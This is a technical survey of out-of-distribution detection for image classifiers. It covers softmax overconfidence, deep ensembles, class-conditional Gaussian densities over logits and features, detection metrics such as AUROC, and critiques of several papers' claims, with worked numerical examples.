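# Detecting unfamiliar inputs with activation densities and adversarially trained ensembles

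## Unfamiliar inputs, predictive uncertainty and how a detector is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. It matters because a neural network classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it has learned, even if the input belongs to none of them. A network trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may do so with high confidence if the photograph contains features that distinguish cats from dogs.

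Two remedies appeared about a year apart. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several networks of the same design from different random starting weights and averaged their predicted probabilities. An average spread over many classes is a reason to distrust the prediction. An optional step, adversarial training, adds to the training data correctly labelled images that have been altered slightly to raise the network's error. Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017), in *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling*, used a single network and fitted a probability density to its raw scores for each class's training images. Confidence in the prediction for a new image then depends on where its scores fall relative to those densities.

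### From an image to class probabilities

Suppose a classifier with three classes, dog, cat and truck, receives a photograph of a dog as a long list of pixel values. Each hidden layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, sums them and applies a simple nonlinear function. The results are that layer's activations. The activations of the last hidden layer are called the penultimate features, and ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 of them. A final linear layer combines these features into one raw score per class. These scores are the pre-softmax activations, or logits, written z₁, z₂ and so on.

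The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the logits for dog, cat and truck are 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest is the network's confidence in its answer. Because of the exponential, a modest change in a logit changes the probabilities substantially. For example, raising the dog logit from 4 to 6 raises the confidence to 0.99. Multiplying an image's pixel values by a constant can have a similar effect.

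The probabilities also sum to one over the known classes, so no output stands for "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network classified the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%.

### Four cases that a detector has to tell apart

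An unfamiliar input is one that comes from a different distribution than the training data. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier papers had not formally defined this notion. They defined a distribution as out-of-distribution if nearly all of its probability mass lies in regions where the training distribution has almost none. Their definition applies to pairs of an image and its label, so a car is unfamiliar to an animal classifier because the animal data contains no images labelled "car".

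The simplest case is an image of an unseen class, which the literature calls a semantic shift. No available label is correct, so the best the system can do is withhold its answer. How hard such images are to detect depends on what they show. For CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as "near" and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as "far". They removed 1,203 images from one near set because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

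Blur, noise or a change of style (a cartoon dog, say) can alter an image of a known class while leaving its label valid, which is called covariate shift. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag such images. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that existing work either dropped them from the test or counted them as out-of-distribution, and objected that a classifier should be able to handle them. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes finding new classes, where every corrupted image of a known class counts as familiar, from catching failures, where only the images that the classifier still labels correctly count as familiar. The choice of goal affects any comparison of the two remedies, because Subramanya and colleagues tested theirs on distorted images of known classes, whereas Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used unseen classes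 to test for unfamiliarity.

Some images are ambiguous without being unfamiliar. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ordinary in a set of handwritten digits, but two careful people may read it differently. A good detector of unfamiliar inputs does not flag it, even if the system sends it to a human for other reasons.

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly in a direction chosen to raise the network's error. It looks the same to a human, and its original label still holds, but the network may give a wrong answer with high confidence. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call these images "a particularly hard case" of out-of-distribution examples, which makes sense because their pixel values are very close to those of familiar images.

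### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, while epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) give a practical way to tell them apart by adding the input to the training set and updating the model. This reduces epistemic uncertainty about that input but not aleatoric uncertainty.

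The uncertainty about the scrawl between 1 and 7 is aleatoric, because more labels would only confirm that readers disagree. A photograph of a shoe shown to a digit classifier raises epistemic uncertainty. Its aleatoric uncertainty is undefined, because such an image never occurs among digits and so the probability of each digit label given the image is undefined. Corrupted images can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Heavy blur destroys detail that no amount of training can restore, and a network trained only on sharp images also has not learned to handle blurred ones. The uncertainty about an adversarial example is mostly epistemic, because the label is clear to a person.

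Harang and Rudd (2018), in *Towards Principled Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Networks*, divide uncertainty differently. They distinguish uncertainty intrinsic to the data, uncertainty due to a model with too little or too much capacity, and "open set" uncertainty, which arises when new classes or shifted data appear once the model is in use. They suggest that methods that estimate where the training data lie suit open-set uncertainty better than Bayesian methods, which work with many possible models at once.

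A common single measure of doubt is predictive entropy, computed from the final class probabilities:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

With natural logarithms, entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log K, when K classes share it equally. The prediction for the dog photograph above has an entropy of 0.27, out of a maximum of 1.10. If the network splits the probability for a digit evenly between 1 and 7, the entropy is 0.69, out of a maximum of 2.30.

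A network trained on digits could give a shoe the same even split between classes as an ambiguous digit, or a much more confident answer. Mukhoti and colleagues added ambiguous digits to MNIST, trained networks on the mixture and tested them on pictures of clothing. Entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but for clothing it took almost any value, and the same picture could get low entropy from one network and high entropy from another trained on the same data. Li and colleagues found a similar confusion in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its images contain several objects and so have more than one valid label. When they paired such an image with one from an unseen class, softmax-based scores ranked the image from the unseen class as more uncertain in only about 60% of pairs. An ensemble offers a way to separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity,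 because part of its entropy reflects disagreement among its members.

### Calibration and the quality of probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If a bin holds 200 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and 170 of them are correct, its gap is 0.10. Many networks are overconfident by this measure. Temperature scaling can correct this by dividing all logits by one constant, fitted after training. *VOLTA* (2026) cites the method as simple and effective, and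 also cites evidence that some newer architectures are both accurate and well calibrated without it.

Two other measures compare each prediction with the true label. Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The Brier score is the squared difference between each class's predicted probability and its ideal value (one for the correct class, zero for the rest), averaged over classes. Lower is better for both. In the dog example, the negative log-likelihood is 0.07 and the Brier score is 0.002. If the picture had shown a truck, the same prediction would have scored 4.07 and 0.61. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Negative log-likelihood has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate its average.

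All of these need a correct label among the known classes, so none applies to an image of an unseen class. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore treated calibration and behaviour on unfamiliar data as separate questions. They had no true probabilities for unseen classes, so they checked whether predictive entropy rose and, in a test on ImageNet photographs, whether confidence fell. They also mixed handwritten digits with images of letters, which the network had never seen, and measured how often its answers above a given confidence were right.

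Good calibration does not imply good detection. A classifier for ten equally common classes that gives each class 10% whatever the image is perfectly calibrated on familiar data, but it is useless as a detector because every input gets the same score. A detector can also work well when calibration is poor. In the noise experiment of Hendrycks and Gimpel, 91% was an absurd level of confidence, but real digits usually scored higher still, so a detector that used only the order of the scores did well. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) illustrates the gap between calibration and detection with two invented models. Both have perfect ranking scores, but one separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs at any confidence threshold between 0.15 and 0.9, and the other only between 0.85 and 0.9.

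### Scoring a detector

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input as unfamiliar when the score reaches a threshold. The score may be the predictive entropy, the negative of the highest class probability, or the negative logarithm of a density. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) follows the convention that a higher score means a more unfamiliar input, and reports calibration separately from detection. With unfamiliar inputs as the positive class, the true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags.

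Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The ROC curve plots one against the other over all thresholds, and the area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Of the nine possible pairs, only one is in the wrong order, because the unfamiliar image at 0.5 scores below the familiar one at 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

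Plain softmax confidence already does fairly well on this measure. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report that its AUROC ranges from 0.75 to 0.99 across datasets and architectures, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1% to 5%. A new method therefore has fairly little room to show an improvement on the usual tests.

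AUROC covers all thresholds at once, so papers often also report the false-positive rate at a fixed detection rate, usually 95%. The meaning of this rate depends on which class counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as positive, so their figure is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, treats familiar inputs as positive, so its figure is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when 95% of familiar ones are accepted. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) warn that these are different metrics with the same name. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves it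 unchanged.

A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold in use. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier with the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images. It missed 4% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small object photographs. It missed 51% of house-number images, although its AUROC on them was 0.90. Someone deploying the detector must choose one threshold without knowing which kind of unfamiliar image will arrive.

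A detector's alarms are less reliable when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 90% of these while flagging 5% of familiar inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its 5,085 alarms are true. AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are true and recall is the detection rate. For half the alarms in this example to be true at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

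## Confidence from class densities over pre-softmax activations

Raising the dog logit from 4 to 6 in the earlier example made the classifier more confident, even if the photograph contained no more evidence of a dog. Subramanya and colleagues began with the general problem that multiplying every logit by the same number k above 1 always raises the largest softmax probability. Softmax confidence therefore depends partly on the size of the logits, regardless of the training data. They intended their density method to remove this dependence.

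### Scaling the logits

The proof is short. Let zᵢ be the largest logit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(zᵢ) gives

pᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − zᵢ)

None of the differences zⱼ − zᵢ is positive. Multiplying the logits by k multiplies each difference by k, so the negative ones become more negative and their exponentials shrink. This lowers the denominator and raises pᵢ, unless all the logits are equal, in which case every probability stays the same. For the logits 4, 1 and 0, a factor of 1.5 raises the top probability from 0.936 to 0.987. Subramanya and colleagues claim a strict increase in every case, and in their appendix they treat an inequality between two sums as if it had to hold for each term. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) state the result correctly in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, with "at least as high" in place of "higher".

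Subramanya and colleagues illustrated the effect with an ImageNet photograph and VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier. The network's confidence was 0.9249 for the original photograph, 0.8791 when they multiplied the pixel values by 0.7, and 0.9687 when they multiplied by 1.3.

They explained this by arguing that a change of scale in the input passes through every layer to the logits. This is exactly true only if no layer adds a constant. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so k times the input gives k times the output. But most layers also add a learned constant, the bias, which does not grow with the input. For example, suppose a classifier has one input x and the two logits x and 2x − 3. At x = 1 the logits are 1 and −1, so the confidence in the first class is 0.88. Doubling x gives logits of 2 and 1, and the confidence drops to 0.73.

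As x grows further, the second class becomes the most probable, and its probability reaches 0.999 at x = 10. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in general. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a last region and stays there. Further along the line, the constants matter less and the gap between the largest logit and the others grows. Confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in that region. However, the theorem needs unbounded inputs and pixel values have an upper limit, so it does not guarantee that brightening a photograph by 30% raises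 the confidence.

Training adds to the problem. Wei and colleagues observed that once the network classifies a training image correctly, enlarging the logits reduces the loss further. In their CIFAR-10 network, the logits kept growing during training for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Their LogitNorm method divides each logit vector by its length during training, so that only its direction affects the loss. They used ordinary softmax confidence as the detection score, with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. With LogitNorm, the CIFAR-10 network accepted 8% of house-number images, compared with 50% after standard training. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the average acceptance rate over six unfamiliar datasets fell from 80% to 58%, but the rate for photographs of places barely changed (81% to 80%). On some tests, then, the length of the logits causes many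 of the wrong acceptances, and these can be reduced without modelling any density.

### Fitting a Gaussian to each class

For a linear classifier, the traditional measure of confidence is an input's distance from the boundary between classes. Subramanya and colleagues objected that a point with large coordinates is likely to be far from any boundary, even if it is far from the training data. They preferred to measure how close a point is to the training examples of each class.

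Their method starts with a standard softmax network. After training, they run the training images through it again and record the logits. For each class i, they compute the mean μᵢⱼ and variance vᵢⱼ of each logit j over the images of that class. These define one Gaussian per class. To keep the computation simple, they use a diagonal covariance matrix, which treats the logits as varying independently within a class. With ImageNet's 1,000 logits, a full covariance matrix would have 500,500 distinct entries per class, compared with 1,000 on the diagonal.

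A new image still gets the label with the largest logit. To find the confidence, they first evaluate the density of every class at the image's logit vector z:

p(z | i) = Πⱼ exp(−(zⱼ − μᵢⱼ)² / 2vᵢⱼ) / √(2πvᵢⱼ)

Bayes' rule then turns the densities into probabilities:

P(i | z) = p(z | i) P(i) / Σₘ p(z | m) P(m)

Here P(i) is the share of class i in the training data. The result is the class posterior, and its value for the predicted class is the confidence. Like the softmax probabilities, the posteriors sum to one over the known classes.

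Strictly, this is the probability of a class given the logits, not the image. Subramanya and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable because different natural images very rarely produce exactly the same logits, though they concede that the assumption is debatable.

In a Gaussian with many dimensions, nearly all points lie at about the same distance from the centre. If there are d dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, the squared distance of a point from the centre is a sum of d terms that average 1, so it is close to d, and the distance is close to √d. With 1,000 dimensions, nearly all points lie between 29 and 34 units from the centre. Hardly any lie near the centre, although the density is highest there. The Gaussian annulus theorem states that, for any β up to √d, at most a fraction 3exp(−cβ²) of the probability lies outside the shell between √d − β and √d + β, where c is a fixed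 positive constant.

Subramanya and colleagues concluded that almost all points of a class have about the same tiny density, whereas Bayes' rule needs densities that differ widely. They therefore multiplied every variance by d, the number of logits. For a typical point, this raises the exponential factor in the density from exp(−d/2), which is exp(−500) with 1,000 logits, to exp(−1/2).

The step might help for a different reason. Bayes' rule depends only on ratios of densities, so a tiny factor common to all classes cancels. Multiplying the variances by d also flattens each Gaussian, and with more than a few dimensions the full density of a typical point becomes smaller. The posterior changes because all squared distances are divided by d. If the classes have equal variances and are equally common, this divides the log-odds between any two classes by d, which is temperature scaling with the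 temperature fixed at the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, log-odds of 500 between two classes become 0.5, and the posterior drops from a value that a computer cannot distinguish from 1 to 0.62. Distorting the image can then measurably change the confidence.

### Tests on distorted and adversarial images

Subramanya and colleagues reasoned that a good confidence measure should fall steadily as an image deteriorates. They tested LeNet-5, a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, on MNIST, and VGG-16 on the ImageNet validation set. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and up to 100 on ImageNet, where they run from 0 to 255. They also blurred the images, using a kernel with a standard deviation of up to 2 on MNIST and 36 on ImageNet, and applied JPEG compression at quality settings from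 100 down to 20.

Under noise, the density-based confidence fell steadily on both datasets, while softmax confidence did not. On MNIST it also fell steadily under blur. On ImageNet, the method brought no gain over softmax for JPEG compression, where both measures correctly declined as quality dropped, or for blur, where neither behaved as hoped. Subramanya and colleagues attributed the blur result to the difficulty of estimating densities in many dimensions. They rescaled both measures in the plots so that a clean image scored 1, so the curves show whether confidence falls relative to the clean image, but not whether its level matches the network's accuracy.

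For the adversarial test, they altered the ImageNet validation images with the DeepFool algorithm and counted a failure whenever confidence was higher for the altered image than for the original. Softmax failed 5,795 times and the density measure 2,214 times, or about 12% and 4% of the 50,000 validation images. This is a clear improvement, but the test is fairly lenient. DeepFool looks for a minimal change that takes an image across a decision boundary, and just beyond the boundary two classes are nearly tied, so even softmax confidence should usually drop. Counting rises in confidence also doesn't show whether a threshold could separate altered images from clean ones, and the test did not include an attacker trying to evade the density measure.

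Subramanya and colleagues did not test images of unseen classes or report an AUROC. *Novelty Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks Using Density Forests* (Wendl, 2018) discussed their method and tested a related one on unseen classes. Wendl trained ten MNIST networks, each without one of the digits, reduced their 128 penultimate features to between 30 and 40 dimensions, and fitted a Gaussian mixture to the reduced features. The log-likelihood under this mixture had a mean AUROC of 0.67 for detecting the missing digit, compared with 0.97 for the highest softmax probability.

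On satellite images of Zurich with eight types of land cover, the mixture averaged 0.65 and softmax 0.56. The whole advantage came from swimming pools, for which the mixture reached 0.99 and softmax 0.26. Over the other seven classes, both averaged 0.60. These figures do not measure the 2017 method, because Wendl used a different layer and a marginal density in place of the class posterior. But they are a reason not to treat results on noisy digits as evidence about unseen digits.

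### Far from every class

Subramanya and colleagues defended the change from boundaries to densities by arguing that points at infinity are at a similar distance from the points of all classes, which implies that no class should get much confidence there. The ratio of the distances does approach one. With Gaussians, however, Bayes' rule depends on the difference between the squared distances, which can grow without limit.

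A case with a single activation z makes this easy to check. Suppose that two classes are equally common and have means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 1. The log-odds in favour of the first class are

log [p(z | 1) / p(z | 2)] = [(z + 2)² − (z − 2)²] / 2 = 4z

and its posterior is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−4z)). The marginal density is the average of the two class densities, ½p(z | 1) + ½p(z | 2).

| z | Distances from the two means | Posterior of the first class | Log marginal density |
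|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 2 | 0.5 | −2.9 |
| 2 | 0 and 4 | 0.9997 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 2 and 6 | 0.9999999 | −3.6 |
| 10 | 8 and 12 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −33.6 |

At z = 10 the activation is eight standard deviations from the nearer mean, where training examples almost never fall. Yet the posterior is closer to 1 there than at z = 2, the mean of the class. The posterior is a softmax with logits 2z and −2z, so doubling z doubles the log-odds, and the method has the same flaw it was meant to fix. The log marginal density, by contrast, falls by 32 between z = 2 and z = 10. Bayes' rule discards the information that both class densities are tiny, because it divides each of them by the marginal density. Increasing the variances by a constant factor only moves the problem to larger z, because the log-odds still grow in proportion to z.

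The same thing happens with any number of classes and dimensions if all classes share one covariance matrix. The squared terms in z cancel, leaving a softmax over linear functions of z. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, published this equivalence and used it to justify fitting Gaussians to penultimate features. They also warned that posterior-based confidence can be high for abnormal inputs far from the decision boundary, and based their own score on the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) derives the same equivalence for equally common classes and contrasts it with an ideal detector that thresholds the input's density. *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives an example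 of an outlier with a higher classifier score but a lower class density than a familiar input.

Subramanya and colleagues gave each class its own variances, so the squared terms do not cancel in their method. Far out in a given direction, the class with the broadest Gaussian in that direction therefore has the highest posterior. Suppose the class at −2 has a variance of 4 instead of 1. At z = 10 its log density is −19.6, and that of the class at 2 is −32.9. The posterior of the class at −2 is 0.999998, even though the other mean is closer. If the network's largest logit is for the class at 2, the reported confidence drops almost to zero and the input stands out. If it is for the broader class, the confidence is almost 1. The confidence therefore depends on how widely the classes spread rather than on how unfamiliar the input is.

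How much this matters in practice depends on where unfamiliar images fall in logit space. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Unfamiliar images tended to have a lower top logit and higher remaining logits. Such images lie between the classes more often than far beyond them, and both softmax confidence and the class posterior are lower between classes. The posterior can therefore work tolerably well on many unfamiliar images, for the same reason that softmax does, but it offers no protection against those with unusually large logits.

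Confidence can be made to behave as Subramanya and colleagues intended. Hein and colleagues proved that in a radial basis function network, it approaches an even split between classes far from the training data. The logits of such a network are weighted sums of bell-shaped functions centred on training points. Far from those points the functions shrink to zero, so the logits do too, and the softmax of equal logits is uniform.

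One can also add an explicit alternative to the known classes. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) combines a classifier with two Gaussian mixtures over the inputs, one for familiar data and one for unfamiliar data. Its model assigns equal probability to every class if the input is unfamiliar. In the one-dimensional example, one could add a background Gaussian with mean 0, standard deviation 10 and a prior probability of 1%. At z = 2, the background has a posterior probability of only 0.002, so the confidence hardly changes. At z = 10, it has nearly all the probability, and the confidence in either class is 0.5.

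The class posterior can also be unreliable on familiar inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues showed that a mixture with one Gaussian per class cannot, in general, both best model the density of the activations and give the best-calibrated class probabilities. They fitted such a mixture to three synthetic classes in which 4% of the labels were wrong. The mixture assigned no aleatoric uncertainty to a point that the wrong labels had made ambiguous. They therefore kept the softmax probabilities to measure ambiguity and used the marginal density only to measure unfamiliarity.

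### Later work on the distribution of logits

Some later methods still compare an image's logits with those of the training set but drop the class posterior. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses the distance from an image's logit vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among those of the training images. This distance is large where training examples are sparse, so it can stand in for a density estimate without assuming that the density has a particular shape. It also keeps growing as a point moves away from the data. A variant also uses the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour within a class to account for ambiguity between classes.

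In *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, Chen, Sung and Kusari (2024) fit a Gaussian process to the logits. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its predictions typically become less certain farther from the data. They set the decision boundary using only familiar images, and report better detection than earlier methods when no unfamiliar examples are available for training.

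Taha, Hennig and Knoth (2022), in *Confidence estimation of classification based on the distribution of the neural network*, instead compare the logits of a single image with one another. One of their measures is the gap between the two largest logits divided by the absolute value of their sum. For the logits 4, 1 and 0 this is 3/5, and it stays 3/5 if all three are multiplied by ten. The measure therefore avoids the scaling flaw, but for the same reason it cannot detect an abnormally long logit vector. They designed it to filter out wrong answers, and found that different networks need different thresholds. To let through only 10% of the errors, they needed a threshold of 0.99 for a language model and 0.78 for an image classifier of equal accuracy.

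*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) covers methods that use Gaussians over logits differently, assigning one to each individual input. The Gaussian's spread represents uncertainty about what the network's output for that input should be, given finite training data, rather than the variation of logits across the training set.

*Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) still uses the class posterior itself. It fits a Gaussian with its own covariance matrix to each class of CLIP's image embeddings, the vectors by which CLIP represents images, and computes the posterior assuming that all classes are equally common. Each class's score combines the Mahalanobis distance to its mean with a penalty for a wide spread. The penalty is fixed for each class, but the distance term grows with the square of the distance.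 Far from all the means, the broadest class therefore gets nearly all the probability despite its penalty.

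## How unusual an activation is: marginal density and the choice of layer

The class posterior discards the marginal density, which is the sum of the class densities weighted by how common each class is:

p(z) = Σᵢ P(i) p(z | i)

In this section, z denotes the activations of the chosen layer. The marginal density p(z) is small wherever training activations are rare, regardless of the predicted class, so −log p(z) can serve as an unfamiliarity score. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network’s Activations*, call this score the surprise of observing an activation and use it to estimate epistemic uncertainty. They estimate aleatoric uncertainty from the entropy of the class posterior, so a single fitted density provides both estimates.

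### From training images to a threshold

The method runs the training images through an already trained network and stores the activations of one layer. If the layer has thousands of activations, principal component analysis (PCA) can project them onto the few hundred directions in which the training data vary most. The method then fits a density p(z | i) to the activations of each class i and sets P(i) to the fraction of training images in that class. Postels and colleagues group the images by the network's predicted label, not the true one. A new image goes through the same network and projection, and its score is −log p(z).

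The last step is to choose a threshold using familiar images that were not used to fit anything. With 2,000 such images, placing the threshold at the 100th highest score flags 5% of them. Scores on the training images would be misleading, because a flexible density can fit those images too closely. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) found that the scores of familiar CIFAR-100 test images had shifted away from those of the training images, and they suspected overfitting. No universal threshold exists, because the value of a density depends on the units of the activations. Multiplying all activations in a 512-dimensional layer by ten lowers log p(z) by 1,179 for every image without changing their ranking.

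### Models of the density

The simplest model is one Gaussian per class, with mean μᵢ and covariance matrix Σᵢ:

p(z | i) = exp(−Dᵢ² / 2) / √((2π)ᵈ |Σᵢ|), where Dᵢ² = (z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)

Here d is the number of dimensions, |Σᵢ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix, and Dᵢ is the Mahalanobis distance from the class mean. The model assumes that each class forms a single elliptical cloud. A full covariance matrix captures correlations between activations but takes many images to estimate. For the 512 penultimate features of ResNet-18, it has 131,328 distinct entries, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. With fewer images than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the distance is undefined.

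Lee and colleagues (2018) pooled the classes instead. They estimated one covariance matrix Σ from the deviation of every training image from its own class mean, and scored a new image by its squared distance to the nearest class:

M(z) = minᵢ (z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)

This assumes that all classes have the same spread and orientation. The score closely tracks the marginal density. If the K classes are equally common, −log p(z) equals M(z)/2 plus a constant and a term between 0 and log K. For ten classes, that term is at most 2.3, whereas M(z) has no upper limit.

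Suppose a layer has two activations, and two equally common classes have means (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Both classes have a standard deviation of 2 in the first activation and 0.5 in the second, with no correlation between them. The points (5, 0) and (3, 2) are both 2 units from the first class's mean, but (5, 0) is one standard deviation away and (3, 2) is four.

| Activation | Ordinary distance to first mean | Mahalanobis distance | −log p(z) | Posterior of first class |
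|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.989 |
| (5, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.9994 |
| (3, 2) | 2 | 4 | 10.5 | 0.989 |

The posterior at (3, 2) is the same as at the class mean because the second activation does not help to separate the classes. That activation does show that the input is unusual, and the marginal density depends on it.

A Gaussian mixture allows a class to consist of several clouds, such as dogs on grass and dogs indoors:

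p(z | i) = Σₘ wᵢₘ N(z; μᵢₘ, Σᵢₘ)

N denotes a Gaussian density, and the weights wᵢₘ of a class sum to one. Someone has to choose the number of clouds, and each has fewer images from which to estimate its covariance. Kernel density estimation goes further and places a small Gaussian of width h on every one of the n training activations:

p(z) = (1/n) Σⱼ N(z; zⱼ, h²I)

Kernel density estimation assumes only that the density changes little over a distance of h, the bandwidth. In hundreds of dimensions, however, even neighbouring activations tend to be far apart, so a small h leaves gaps between them and a large h blurs the whole distribution.

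A normalising flow learns an invertible function t(z) that turns the activations into a standard Gaussian. The density then follows from a change of variables:

log p(z) = log N(t(z); 0, I) + log |det(∂t/∂z)|

The determinant measures how much the function stretches space around z. In one dimension, the function t = (z − μ)/σ has a determinant of 1/σ and gives the ordinary Gaussian. A flow can represent complicated shapes if a smooth invertible function can map them to a Gaussian. Postels and colleagues tried flows for image classification but found Gaussian mixtures sufficient.

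### Density-Softmax

A separate unfamiliarity score leaves the classifier's own probabilities unchanged, so they can still be overconfident. Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, feed the density back into the prediction. They divide the density of the penultimate features by the largest density found among the training images, and multiply every logit gₖ by the result:

pₖ = exp(s gₖ) / Σⱼ exp(s gⱼ), where s = p(z) / max p(z_train)

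This is nearly the ordinary softmax when s is close to 1. As s approaches 0, all the scaled logits do too, and every class gets a probability of about 1/K. The scaling does not change the predicted label, because s is positive.

In the two-dimensional example, the difference between the two logits is 1.5 times the first activation, which gives 4.5, 7.5 and 4.5 for the three points. If (3, 0) has the highest density in the training set, the values of s are 1, 0.60 and 0.0003. Multiplying the logit differences by s gives 4.5, 4.5 and 0.0015. The confidence in the first class becomes 0.989 for the first two points and 0.5004, almost an even split, for the unusual point at (3, 2).

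Bui and Liu argue that a uniform prediction is safest when nothing is known about the label. With ten classes, its negative log-likelihood is 2.30 whatever the true class is. Any other prediction assigns at least one class a probability below 10% and has a higher loss if that class is correct. However, the scaled probabilities no longer distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity. To tell them apart, Bui and Liu suggest using the unscaled softmax to measure ambiguity and the density to measure unfamiliarity, as Mukhoti and colleagues do.

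Training has three stages. The first trains the whole network with a penalty on features that change much more than the image does. The second freezes the feature layers and fits a normalising flow to their output. The third retrains the last layer with the factor s included.

In an ablation on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had an expected calibration error of 0.153 on corrupted test images. Density-Softmax reduced it to 0.086 without the penalty and to 0.060 with it. The density and the retrained last layer thus account for about 70% of the reduction.

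Bui and Liu's formal guarantees are weaker than they look. They claim that their uncertainty estimate always grows with the average distance to the training data, but their proof treats the density as a single bell curve. The claim fails in the one-dimensional example with class means of 2 and −2, where the point 0 is closer to the training data on average than the point 2 (2.0 units against 2.4) but has a lower density. They also claim that if softmax is overconfident at every level, the scaling can only reduce the calibration error, but the scaling may lower confidence too far. If 90% of the answers given with 95% confidence are right, cutting the confidence to 60% widens the gap between confidence and accuracy from 5 to 30 percentage points.

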